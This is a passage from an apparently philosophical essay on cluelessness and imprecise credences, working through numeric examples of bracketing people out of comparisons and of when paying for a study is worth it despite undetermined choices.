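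The difficulty is deciding which people to set aside. In an invented case, an act changes the expected number of survivors by x in one group, by 2 − x in a second and by x − 5 in a third, and the agent's credal set allows any x from −10 to +10. The agent is clueless about each group on its own, and about all three together, since the total is x − 3. But setting aside the third group leaves an expected gain of 2 whatever x is, which favors the act, while setting aside the first leaves an expected loss of 3, which counts against it. Bracketing needs a further rule for such cases, and the agent's ignorance about x doesn't provide one.

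It also needs a defense against DiGiovanni's normative premise, because a comparison that leaves people out omits some of what matters to an impartial agent. A defender can reply that the agent would count these people as soon as it had a determinate view about them, so it isn't leaving them out for being distant or unimportant. DiGiovanni proposes his own version of the idea in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025).

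Seeking information can be clearly better even when the choice itself is undetermined. Suppose a gift saves five lives directly, and its effect on population will either save another 20 lives or cost 20. The donor's credal set gives the bad effect a probability p anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The expected value of giving is 25 − 40p, which runs from 17 down to −7, so she can't say whether to give. Now suppose that a study would reveal which effect is real, at a cost equivalent to one life. If she commissions it and gives only after a favorable result, her expected value is

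25 × (1 − p) − 1 = 24 − 25p,

which runs from 19 to 4. This is higher than the value of giving at once, and higher than zero, for every p in her range. She should commission the study.

For that to work, the donor needs a *proxy*, something she can observe that indicates how the remote effect will turn out. Researchers have tried to measure how saving children changes birth rates, and this effect can be studied, though it is hard to estimate. It is harder to tell whether a larger population is good for people in ten thousand years, and births in the next decade are a weak proxy for that. There is no known proxy for the remote effects of McCabe's keystrokes.

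A commenter in the discussion thread thought it would be very strange if we couldn't even justify learning, but admitted that an agent with a credal set may sometimes pay to avoid free information, and that real information isn't free. Studies take people and money from other uses, and their findings may help someone do harm. The example counts the study as a loss of exactly one life. If the study's remote effects could be anything between −100 and +100 lives, the donor can't say whether to commission it either.
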